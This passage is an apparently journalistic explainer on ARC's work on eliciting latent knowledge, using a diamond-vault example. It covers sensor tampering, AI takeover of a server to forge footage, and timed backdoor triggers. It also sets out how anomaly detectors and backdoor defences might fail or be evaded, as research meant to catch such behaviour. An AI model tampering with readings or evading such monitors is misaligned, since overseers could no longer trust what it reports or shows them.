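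This improves on a predictor that outputs only video, because each interpretation now has a name, but the names may not keep their meanings. In clean data all four statements are true together, so a predictor could use "the camera produced" to mean "the file contains". Bengio and colleagues argue that such a misreading would fit the wider data poorly. Ordinary text contains many stories about forged recordings and lost files, in which what the camera produced differs from what the file contains. These stories should help, though none of them describes what happens to an archive after a takeover. Asked which part of the programme might turn out to be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of these statements might drift. Bengio has arguments that they shouldn't, but can't completely rule it out.

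Dates provide some further protection. Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which no cause has a later date than its effect, so an edit on Friday can't be a cause of a statement about what the camera produced on Tuesday. This works only if the date is that of the camera's original output. If the dataset puts Tuesday's date on a file that somebody altered on Friday, every permitted model gets the record wrong, but the case for accuracy assumes that at least one permitted model is correct.

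The paper's safety theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It says that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny when harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a system that screens a chatbot's replies must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. They give the figure only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. Independence is also what a misread sensor would remove, because a single mistake about the meaning of "the camera produced" would distort every forecast of a takeover. And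 if the Bayesian posterior failed to recognise the danger, the predictor could match it perfectly and still mislead the owner. The theorem leaves open whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers.

No experiment has tested the scheme on this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe what the data conversion must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm, and they leave testing to future work. They suggest comparing a model's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people say, and checking that paraphrases and translations don't change the answers. An owner could add pairs of clips with known faults and ask separately about the camera, the file and the diamond.

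They also say that the design only partly solves ELK, because a network could hold information that it never expresses in words. Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a complete solution. With enough data and computation, the model's confident answers should be trustworthy, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" about things it could work out, and people can refuse any action that it doesn't confidently predict to be safe. In the vault example, people would reject a plan unless the model confidently predicted that the diamond would stay. It is unknown how many good plans this would rule out.

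### Are the overseer's eyes part of the sensor?

Settling which file counts as the reading would still leave open which step in the recording chain the predictor forecasts. Suppose the owner stops trusting cameras, visits the vault every evening and writes down whether the diamond is there. The chain now includes the light reaching the owner's eye, the belief the owner forms and the note the owner writes. A predictor trained on the notes might forecast any of the three, and on an ordinary evening they all agree about whether the diamond is there.

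The owner could wrongly conclude that the diamond is on the pedestal if someone projects an image of it there, drugs the owner or forges the note. Staff can compare a camera's stored file with the device's own copy, but they can't make the same comparison for the owner because nobody has a copy of what the owner's eye received. The owner's judgement is also the standard for checking all the other sensors, so a plan that deceives the owner could pass every check.

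Christiano's test is whether an AI would deliberately kill people or give an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question despite knowing better. He sets this narrower test in reply to the objection that a staged result may not be obviously worse than a real one if people stay sane and can never tell the difference. An AI that knows the thing on the pedestal is a projection fails the test if it answers "yes, the diamond is there", even if the owner never finds out.

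### Could the readings come from a simulation?

The predictor might also suspect that its data come from a simulated vault, a problem called anthropic capture. Hubinger and colleagues warn that asking about unlikely events strengthens this suspicion, because events that are very unlikely in the physical world are easy to arrange in a simulation.

With invented numbers, suppose the odds of a simulation start at one in a billion. The owner asks for a forecast that assumes a random number generator produces a particular result, one with a probability of one in a trillion. If the result would be certain in the simulation, the odds become

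10^−9 × 10^12 = 1,000

to 1 in favour of the simulation. The owner can avoid this by asking only about fairly likely events, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the benefit of asking about hypothetical situations. Asking about the past doesn't help either, although it can reduce the chance that a model predicts the output of a dangerous AI.

Bengio and colleagues use a prior that gives some probability to every causal model in a very broad class, which could include simulations, and favours models with short descriptions. They expect only a small part of that class to contain the machinery for a difficult, harmful outcome.

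Hubinger and colleagues also consider whether a predictor might understand the simulation hypothesis but disregard it on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They think this would probably require training something more like an agent, which they hoped to avoid by using a predictor.

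## Can the predictor's internal reasons reveal tampering without a definition of a sensor?

The training remedies try to make the predictor adopt one particular meaning of "reading", but for each remedy Christiano could find another meaning that fit the same examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead flags inputs on which a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason, without trying to change what the predictor means by "reading". The owner of the vault would ask whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason as on ordinary nights, and would reject the plan if not.

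In the takeover plan, machines seize the server and fill the archive with forged footage. On ordinary nights, a final-record predictor forecasts a diamond because the diamond will reflect light into a camera and nobody will alter the file. Under the takeover plan, it forecasts a diamond because the machines will put an image of one in the file. This reason is different, so the test flags the plan. A camera-output predictor would forecast the break-in, so the plan would score badly even without the test. The owner doesn't need to know which predictor training produced, so clean footage may be enough for this method.

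ARC prefers this approach to hardening sensors because it doesn't depend on strong assumptions about what the predictor has learned.

### Explaining why the diamond appears

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the method informally. The owner starts with situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does stay there. For these situations, the predictor forecasts millions of pixels that form images of a diamond, consistent across several camera angles and nearly unchanged from one frame to the next. Random pixels would almost never form this pattern, so something about the predictor must explain it.

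One explanation is that real footage has this pattern, and training adjusted the predictor to match real footage. But ARC wants an explanation that refers only to the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the inputs it receives. This explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might keep a list of objects that stay put unless something moves them, while a more sophisticated one might track light reflecting off stable arrangements of atoms. ARC hopes for an argument that makes the pattern unsurprising but that new information could overturn. It doesn't expect anyone to prove that the weights produce the pattern.

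The owner then takes a new plan for which the predictor forecasts a diamond, and tests whether the old explanation still explains the forecast. In ARC's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The old explanation was that the image stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay in place, but here it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

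Ordinary anomaly detection would miss the forged archive. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that are too far from the average. Forged footage of an intact diamond is close to the average by any such measurement. MAD, which Xu developed with Christiano at ARC, examines how the predictor arrived at the forecast, so it can reject a case that looks ordinary or accept one that looks strange.

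The owner also has to decide which part of the system to test. Suppose a planner guards the vault for ten years and then takes over. It picks both plans for the same reason, that they score highest, so a test of its reasoning might find nothing new. Xu suggests leaving out the planner and testing only the steps from a given action to the forecast image, and from the image to the judgement that it shows a diamond.

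### How rare can an honest reason be?

A real network will probably have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and the owner won't know which of them are bad. ARC first considers a simple case with *N* separate reasons, which produce the good appearance with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. If the owner prepared the data carefully, the bad reasons together should account for no more than a small share of the total, ε. ARC's rule has two parts:

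- A set of reasons is plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on clean data.
- The test flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

The table applies the rule to four invented reasons, with ε = 0.001.

| Why the predictor forecasts a diamond | Share on clean data | Share left if a set omits it | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.7 | 0.3 | Pass |
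| The lock stops the thief | 0.299 | 0.701 | Pass |
| A passer-by scares the thief away | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Flag |
| A picture covers the lens | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Flag |

A plausibly good set needs a share of at least 0.999. The absence of thieves and the lock provide exactly that between them, so a set can omit both the passer-by and the picture, and the test flags both. No plausibly good set can omit the lock. (The picture appears in the table because the predictor may give tampering some probability even if no training example contains it.)

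Changing ε doesn't separate the honest rare reason from the dishonest one. At ε = 0.0006, a set can omit either reason but not both, so the test still flags both. If ε is below 0.0005, a set can omit neither, and the picture passes. In this simple case, the test flags every reason whose own share is ε or less. For the test to flag the dishonest reason but not the passer-by, the owner has to change the data, for instance by staging enough interrupted thefts to raise the passer-by's share above ε.

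The passer-by sets off a false alarm only once in 2,000 ordinary cases, which most owners could tolerate. The test gives far more false alarms when success has many rare causes. If 600 reasons with a share of 0.0005 each, all but one of them honest, replaced the lock, the passer-by and the picture, the test would flag about 30 per cent of ordinary cases. ARC gives a more extreme example, in which a billion equally important factors keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, but considers false alarms of this kind manageable. The owner could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for plans whose mix of reasons is closer to the mix in training.

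The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a reason. ARC says that choosing a set should resemble picking terms from a sum, without cherry-picking individual cases. If "every clean case except this one" counted as a reason, then for any new case, someone could build a plausibly good set that excluded it, and the test would flag everything.

### New defences look like anomalies

Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault while the owner was collecting data. A thief then arrives, and the AI proposes a clever trap. The predictor forecasts a diamond because the trap will work. That reason played almost no part in the clean data, so the test flags the trap as well as the picture over the lens. ARC acknowledges that its anomaly detection "may work too well" in such cases. This is a serious problem, because the owner built the system to find defences that people couldn't have found.

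A former ARC researcher offered a more exotic case. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The former researcher found it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the diamond staying for the usual reason while still excluding sensor tampering. Others at ARC agreed that a test based only on examples would flag the nanobots, but they disagreed with the former researcher about how common such alarms would be. The former researcher expected them constantly, whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues thought only something more outlandish would trigger one. The former researcher also doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had a working algorithm.

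Xu is optimistic because a model can use old reasoning on new inputs, and the test shouldn't flag those cases. A program that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen. A system that writes news reports could cover an unexpected coup the way it covers everything else, by describing what its cameras show.

However, Xu also wants the test to flag anything that stayed constant throughout training and then changes. For example, a system might check each day whether day 50 has arrived and take over if it has. If training stops at day 40, part of the explanation for its good behaviour is that the check always returned the same result. On day 50 that part of the explanation fails, so the test flags the system before anyone knows what it will do next. Xu concedes that the same principle would flag a harmless system the first time it sees the year 2024,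 if every date in its training data was earlier.

When the world changes slowly, people can inspect each flagged case and add the harmless ones to a list of approved mechanisms. They don't have time to do this when a thief is already at the door. ARC also points out that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman. It could carry out plans that no person understood, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for a familiar reason.

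### The diamond as a shared cause

Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but be in the vault for any reason. To apply this, the owner has to separate "the diamond is safe" from whatever made it safe. ARC doesn't think a single sensor is enough to do that, because nothing distinguishes the diamond from the other steps that lead to the reading. With two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, the owner can look for the point where their causal histories meet.

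Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal half the time during training. Each sensor then gives a good reading half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would give good readings 25 per cent of the time. In fact they do so 50 per cent of the time, because the diamond drives both. Covariance measures the difference:

P(both good) − P(camera good) × P(plate good) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

ARC's proposed repair uses this quantity. A set of reasons must still account for at least 1 − ε of the joint good readings on clean data. For the new case, it must also explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading individually. The test flags the case if some such set fails to explain why both readings are good together. This can happen because, in the kind of explanation ARC has in mind, a set can include the links that produce each reading without including the links that produce covariance.

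The new trap now passes. A set must include the fact that the trap keeps the diamond safe to explain either reading, and it must include the link from the diamond to the covariance to account for the clean data. With both in the set, the two good readings are expected.

Suppose a thief puts a picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the plate. A set can include the picture's effect on the camera and the rock's effect on the plate. It can leave out any link from these tricks to the covariance, because they hardly ever occurred together in training. The set then leaves the pair of good readings unexplained, so the test flags the plan.

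Xu illustrates the effect on planning with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. A planner that wants both sensors on at the lowest cost pulls the last two and lets the robber in. The repaired test rules out that plan, so the planner pays three dollars for the wall.

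Filan objected that the two tricks do share a cause, since the AI wants the diamond to appear safe and is good at getting what it wants. Xu answered that the explanation needs more detail, because an AI's wanting a result doesn't explain how a particular action brings it about, and the action still has to deceive each sensor. Xu admitted that this part of the theory was confusing. ARC had already put the repair mostly on hold in 2022, until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

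### Two sensors and one server

ARC doesn't apply the repair to the datacenter, where the camera and the plate send their readings to the same server. The server comes after the diamond in the causal history of both readings, so a search for their last shared cause could return the server instead of the diamond. The analysis below extends ARC's rule to this case using invented figures. The result seems to depend on how the server behaved during training.

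If the server copied every reading faithfully, its behaviour never varied, so all the covariance between readings comes from the diamond. Suppose machines later seize the server and write a good file for each sensor. A set of reasons can include the forgery's effect on each file and leave out any effect on the covariance, so the test flags the takeover, as the owner would want.

Outages complicate this. When the server fails, both files come out blank, and both readings stop being good for a reason unrelated to the diamond. Let *d* be the fraction of the time that the diamond is on its pedestal and *q* the fraction that the server is down, and suppose the two are independent. One standard way to divide the covariance is to separate the part that remains while the server is running from the part due to its going up and down. The second part is a share of

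*dq* / (1 − *d* + *dq*).

| Diamond present in training | Server down in training | Server's share of the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 100% | 1% | 100% |

The last row is the most worrying, because it would apply to an owner who collected data only on successful nights. A diamond that is always present can't contribute to any covariance, so only the server ever made the two readings change together.

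With ε = 0.001, an outage rate of 1 per cent is enough to force the server's link into every plausibly good set. That could let the takeover through, depending on how finely the explanation describes the link. "Whatever the server does determines both files" would explain two forged files that show a good result, but "a power cut blanks both files" would not. Without a formal account of explanation, nobody can say which description the method would use. The danger would be greater if staff had filled gaps in the training data with stock recordings of a safe diamond, because edits on the server would then have made both files look good in the training data.

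The owner can reduce this problem by leaving outages out of the data, removing the diamond often during training, and sending the two readings to servers that different people run. The owner needs these precautions in order to use new defences, but they require knowing which steps the sensors share. So although the basic test needs no account of the recording chain, the precautions require part of one.

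### How clean must the data be?

Xu told Filan that the method assumes a clean dataset. One possible starting point is an untrained network, whose actions are too incoherent to deceive every sensor. People would then have to check that later versions get their good results for the same reasons. Xu didn't claim to know how to complete this argument.

The owner also needs varied data, which is hard to keep free of tampering. Unusual examples reduce false alarms, but people are also most likely to overlook tampering in them. If overlooked tampering accounts for more than ε of the good results, every plausibly good set may have to include it, and the same trick will then pass the test in future.

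Better sensors don't automatically help either. If the owner adds a sixth camera to five old ones, the test still defines a safe diamond by the first five. Xu suggests using the old cameras to check a new clean dataset that includes the sixth. This should work if upgrades are gradual, but not if somebody replaces all the cameras at once.

### What counts as an explanation?

In 2022, ARC said it had no adequate notion of explanation, and about a third of its research went into finding one. To make the question more concrete, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps to estimate a network's average output. The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC wants an algorithm that instead works from the network's structure and is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

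Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. If it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because its analysis provides no reason to expect the other inputs to resemble those 100. It could give 1 only with an explanation, based on the network's structure, of why the output is always 1. This strictness matters for tampering because a predictor's good record on the cases people have checked is weak evidence of how it would handle a takeover. But ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the key requirement for these estimates.

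MAD has received less attention. In a 2026 overview, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center calls it an optional part of the programme that is "mostly on the back burner". According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for one. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. They are currently studying why models perform well, which they would need to understand before they could recognise good performance for the wrong reasons.

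Other researchers have built detectors without a formal definition. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test how far trusted examples can account for a new output. They draw many slightly altered versions of a model's weights and record how the model's error changes on each trusted example and on the new case, where they treat the model's original answer as correct. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same internal mechanism for both. They treat a weak correlation as an anomaly.

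This needs a trusted set but no definition of a sensor, so the vault's owner could try it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They argue that a backdoor must occupy parts of the model that can change without disturbing normal behaviour, which is why its errors move separately. A forecast of a takeover may not be so separate, because the predictor would work it out from the same knowledge of machines, servers and files that it uses every day. Results for detectors of this general kind are also uneven. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found none that was effective across all their models and tasks.

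An imperfect detector is riskier when a planner searches for plans that pass it, because the search keeps any tampering plan that the detector misses. Even a perfect notion of explanation would help only if tampering made a detectable difference inside the predictor, and ARC is uncertain whether it does.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

A large network's explanation could be as big as the network and as hard for a person to read. ARC therefore wants one algorithm to find the explanation and another to use it. The first would run alongside training and record each piece of structure as it formed. If this took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

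The clearest progress is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the network's internal values, without running any inputs through the network. ARC had this type of calculation in mind when it sketched the repair with the camera and the pressure plate.

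For networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling would usually have missed such events. If this worked for a trained predictor, it could help the owner choose ε, which has to be larger than the probability of tampering.

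Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and they identify trained networks as a key challenge. Training selects weights for what they do, so the weights lose the independence that makes random networks predictable. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part randomness, but leave this to future work. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reports substantial but incomplete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of weights is trained. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to find structure and turn it into useful advice for an estimator in even one non-trivial problem.

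Real inputs are a further obstacle because the random-network results assume inputs from a known mathematical distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for footage of a vault. The Alignment Research Center has spent little time on this problem, though Winer thinks it now consists of well-defined technical questions. The proposed approach is to learn about the inputs from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. Winer argues for treating them differently because training may have optimised the model to fool people, whereas natural inputs haven't been optimised to do so.

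Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and assessed the research programme's chances in *Returning to ARC*. The programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the network by training, which Christiano puts at less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually been able to explain the surprising patterns they discovered, but they found both the patterns and the explanations by hand. Nobody knows whether patterns found by gradient descent can be explained as reliably.

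Christiano still believes explanations would let developers train models on the causes of good readings instead of the readings themselves. ARC has done little recent work on that step because Christiano expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

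## What if success and tampering cannot be told apart from inside the predictor?

Mechanistic anomaly detection can work only if some efficient procedure can distinguish a familiar reason for a forecast from an unfamiliar one. ARC hopes that such a procedure always exists but can't prove it. Its closest example of a case where none might exist comes from number theory.

### A test that primes and a few other numbers pass

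The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a whole number *n* is prime. To run it, you pick a random smaller number *a* (the base), raise it to the power *n*, and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes with every base. Composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, occasionally pass too, but those that do usually fail with a second base. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, rare composites that pass with every base.

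The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. So *a*^560 also leaves a remainder of 1 for each of the three primes, and *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a*. (If *p* does divide *a*, both remainders are 0.) The difference between *a*^561 and *a* is therefore a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

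A prime *n* passes much more simply, because its only prime factor is *n* itself and *n* − 1 divides itself. The number 561 passes because three separate divisions happen to come out exactly.

Such coincidences are rare. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes with every base is prime more than 99 per cent of the time. But suppose a computer searches between 10 and 10,000 for a number that passes with every base and ends in 5. All the candidates are multiples of 5, so none of them is prime. The search returns 1,105 or 2,465, both Carmichael numbers.

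ARC's version of the analogy uses sensors that show smiling faces, but it works equally well for the vault:

| Prime numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test | The predictor's forecast of the readings |
| A number passes | The forecast shows a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond stays on its pedestal |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan tampers with the readings |
| The number must also end in 5 | The plan must also defeat a skilled thief |

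The Fermat test never directly checks whether a number is prime. It does the same arithmetic on 561, which is composite, as on 563, which is prime, and both can pass. A predictor might likewise use one calculation to predict that the sensors will show a diamond, both for plans that succeed and for some that tamper with the sensors, without distinguishing the two. A planner could still run that calculation on millions of plans and pick one for which it predicts a diamond.

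### A better test exists, but somebody had to find it

The Rabin-Miller test exposes 561 with a little more arithmetic. It starts from *a*^560, which leaves a remainder of 1, and keeps halving the exponent. With base 2, the remainders after division by 561 are:

- 2^560 gives 1.
- 2^280 gives 1.
- 2^140 gives 67.

Since 2^280 is the square of 2^140, 67 must be a square root of 1 modulo 561, and 67 × 67 = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1 confirms this. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1 (which is the same as 560 here), because a prime that divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) must divide one of the two brackets. As 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is composite. The calculation also gives factors of 561, since 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 68 shares the factor 17.

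An efficient procedure can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so the analogy is not a true example of indistinguishable mechanisms. ARC said it had no example of a function that reaches the same output by two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell which was at work. Prime numbers still worry ARC because the better tests were so hard to find. People knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a reliable and efficient replacement in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically.

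One possible way is to describe the stronger test as a change to the Fermat test, such as "randomise these parts". If describing the change took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the change should be no harder than finding the Fermat test was. ARC thinks this might work for a test that replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown. If *n* is prime, (*a* + *X*)^*n* equals *a* + *X*^*n* modulo *n*, and a suitable version of this check usually fails for composites. Even then, gradient descent might learn the Fermat test easily but have difficulty learning the change.

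A commenter on ARC's article distinguished between the claim that a procedure for telling two mechanisms apart exists and the claim that people have a general method for finding it, given the predictor. Such a procedure exists for prime numbers, but nobody has a general method that would have turned the Fermat test into Rabin-Miller. The vault's owner needs a general method. The commenter argued that it makes sense to concentrate on cases where a procedure for detecting tampering exists, because in any others no algorithm could distinguish good outcomes from faked ones.

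Christiano guessed that there was maybe a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. In its favour, it would be odd for hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without leaving any detectable sign. But the claim would cover every possible circuit, with consequences for number theory and the study of dynamical systems, and such sweeping claims are usually false. Some calculations also show that a structure exists without showing what it is. For example, a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) can show that every worker can be paired with a suitable job without showing who gets which job. Failure to find counterexamples is also weak evidence while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

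### What else would fail

Most other remedies would probably fail too. A company could reward a reporter for honest answers about the diamond, but if no efficient procedure distinguishes a safe diamond from a faked one, gradient descent can't find a reporter that does, however large the reward.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would have the same limit. It helps when a procedure for recognising tampering exists but training gives the predictor no incentive to learn it. If no such procedure exists, a researcher could follow every step of the predictor's calculation and still not know whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, just as someone could follow every multiplication in the Fermat test and not learn whether 561 is prime.

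In debate, AI systems argue for and against a proposal in front of a human judge. Debate would fail if the best way to plan relied on a predictor that neither side could explain. ARC thinks this might be a less dangerous failure, in which debate produces honest systems that plan worse than their rivals. But if the honest systems planned much worse, companies might abandon them unless all of the companies agreed not to.

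### Hiding a trigger in a circuit

ARC researchers later studied a related problem that they could state exactly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about backdoors in which the trigger is a single input:

1. An attacker picks a function *f* with outputs 0 and 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
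3. The attacker builds a second function, *f**, that differs from *f* at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide a backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's behaviour, runs the new functions on the input, and rejects the input if most of their outputs differ from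 the suspect function's. The samples must be small enough that they usually miss the altered inputs.

Some functions allow a faster defence that only inspects how the function computed its output. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2^60. The paths to the trigger's leaves in *f* and *f** must together contain at least 60 questions, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. At least one of those leaves is therefore 30 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep with a probability of at most 1,000 / 2^30, or about one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in *f**. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf 30 or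 more questions deep.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, but it doesn't extend easily to other programs. They give a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate receives each combination of input values at least one-eighth of the time when the formula is run on random inputs. A defender who looked for gates in unusual states would find nothing, although putting the formula in another form would reveal the rare condition.

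If two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender works for circuits in general. For each defender, there are circuits of reasonable size on which it can't do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The proof starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking outputs. The attacker makes a damaged copy of the key that works everywhere except at the trigger, hard-codes the wrong output for the trigger, and obfuscates the circuit. Obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from.

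This construction fits the commenter's distinction well. For any one of these circuits, there is a very simple procedure that detects the trigger by comparing the input with it. But the defender, who has the circuit and the input, can't efficiently work out that this input is special. Someone with the original key could do so at once by calculating the correct output and comparing it with the circuit's.

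The result doesn't show that the vault's owner will face the same problem. A backdoored function gives a wrong output at the trigger, whereas the predictor's forecast of a forged file is correct. Also, no one is trying to hide anything when a company trains a predictor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense. They also point out that developers have the training data and the full training history, which might help them in the way the original key helps a defender. But the theorem counts against the hope that a circuit and an input are always enough to reveal a hidden mechanism.

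### Do surprising circuits always have an explanation?

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* addresses the earlier question of whether an explanation exists. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3*n* bits into a different string of 3*n* bits. Some inputs end in *n* zeros. The coincidence is that none of these inputs produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. There are 2^(2*n*) such inputs, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing such an output. The chance that none does is

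(1 − 2^−*n*)^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the probability that they all miss is around 10^−445. A circuit with this property presumably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution there is a short proof of that fact. Allowing the 1 per cent makes the conjecture much weaker. However, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence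 conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes it more useful if true, but anyone who accepts the extra assumption and doubts the stronger versions should also doubt the original.

ARC says it might change research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. Even if it is true, that wouldn't be enough for the vault's owner, because the conjecture is only that suitable advice exists. The advice might be hard to find, and it might not distinguish a forged file from an honest one.

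### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

Results about what efficient programs can't do often depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved false in October 2026. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables, takes time exponential in *n* in the worst case. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations, and that a simpler one followed within about a month.

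The backdoor theorem assumes that one-way functions, like the hash functions used in secure logs, exist and that efficient obfuscation is possible, but it doesn't assume the hypothesis. Its two assumptions concern attackers limited to polynomial time, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The new algorithms are far slower. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), only just below exponential.

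The best-supported construction of obfuscation needs the stronger assumption that several problems are subexponentially hard, which usually means that an attack on a key of *k* bits takes at least about 2^(*k*^*c*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. Even this assumption is compatible with the refutation. If *c* = 1/2 and the key has a million bits, the assumption requires an exponent of only 1,000, while *n*/√log *n* for a million variables is about 269,000.

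One of those problems involves groups that cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves, and the refutation has led to new attacks on such curves. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, describes an algorithm from researchers in Bochum that solves the underlying problem for *b*-bit numbers in time 2^O(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4)). That exponent also grows faster than *b*^*c* for any *c* below 1, so this attack does not refute the assumption either.

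The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't rest on the hypothesis either. Its motivation is the belief that no efficient test can distinguish random reversible circuits from random permutations, and an almost exponential algorithm isn't efficient.

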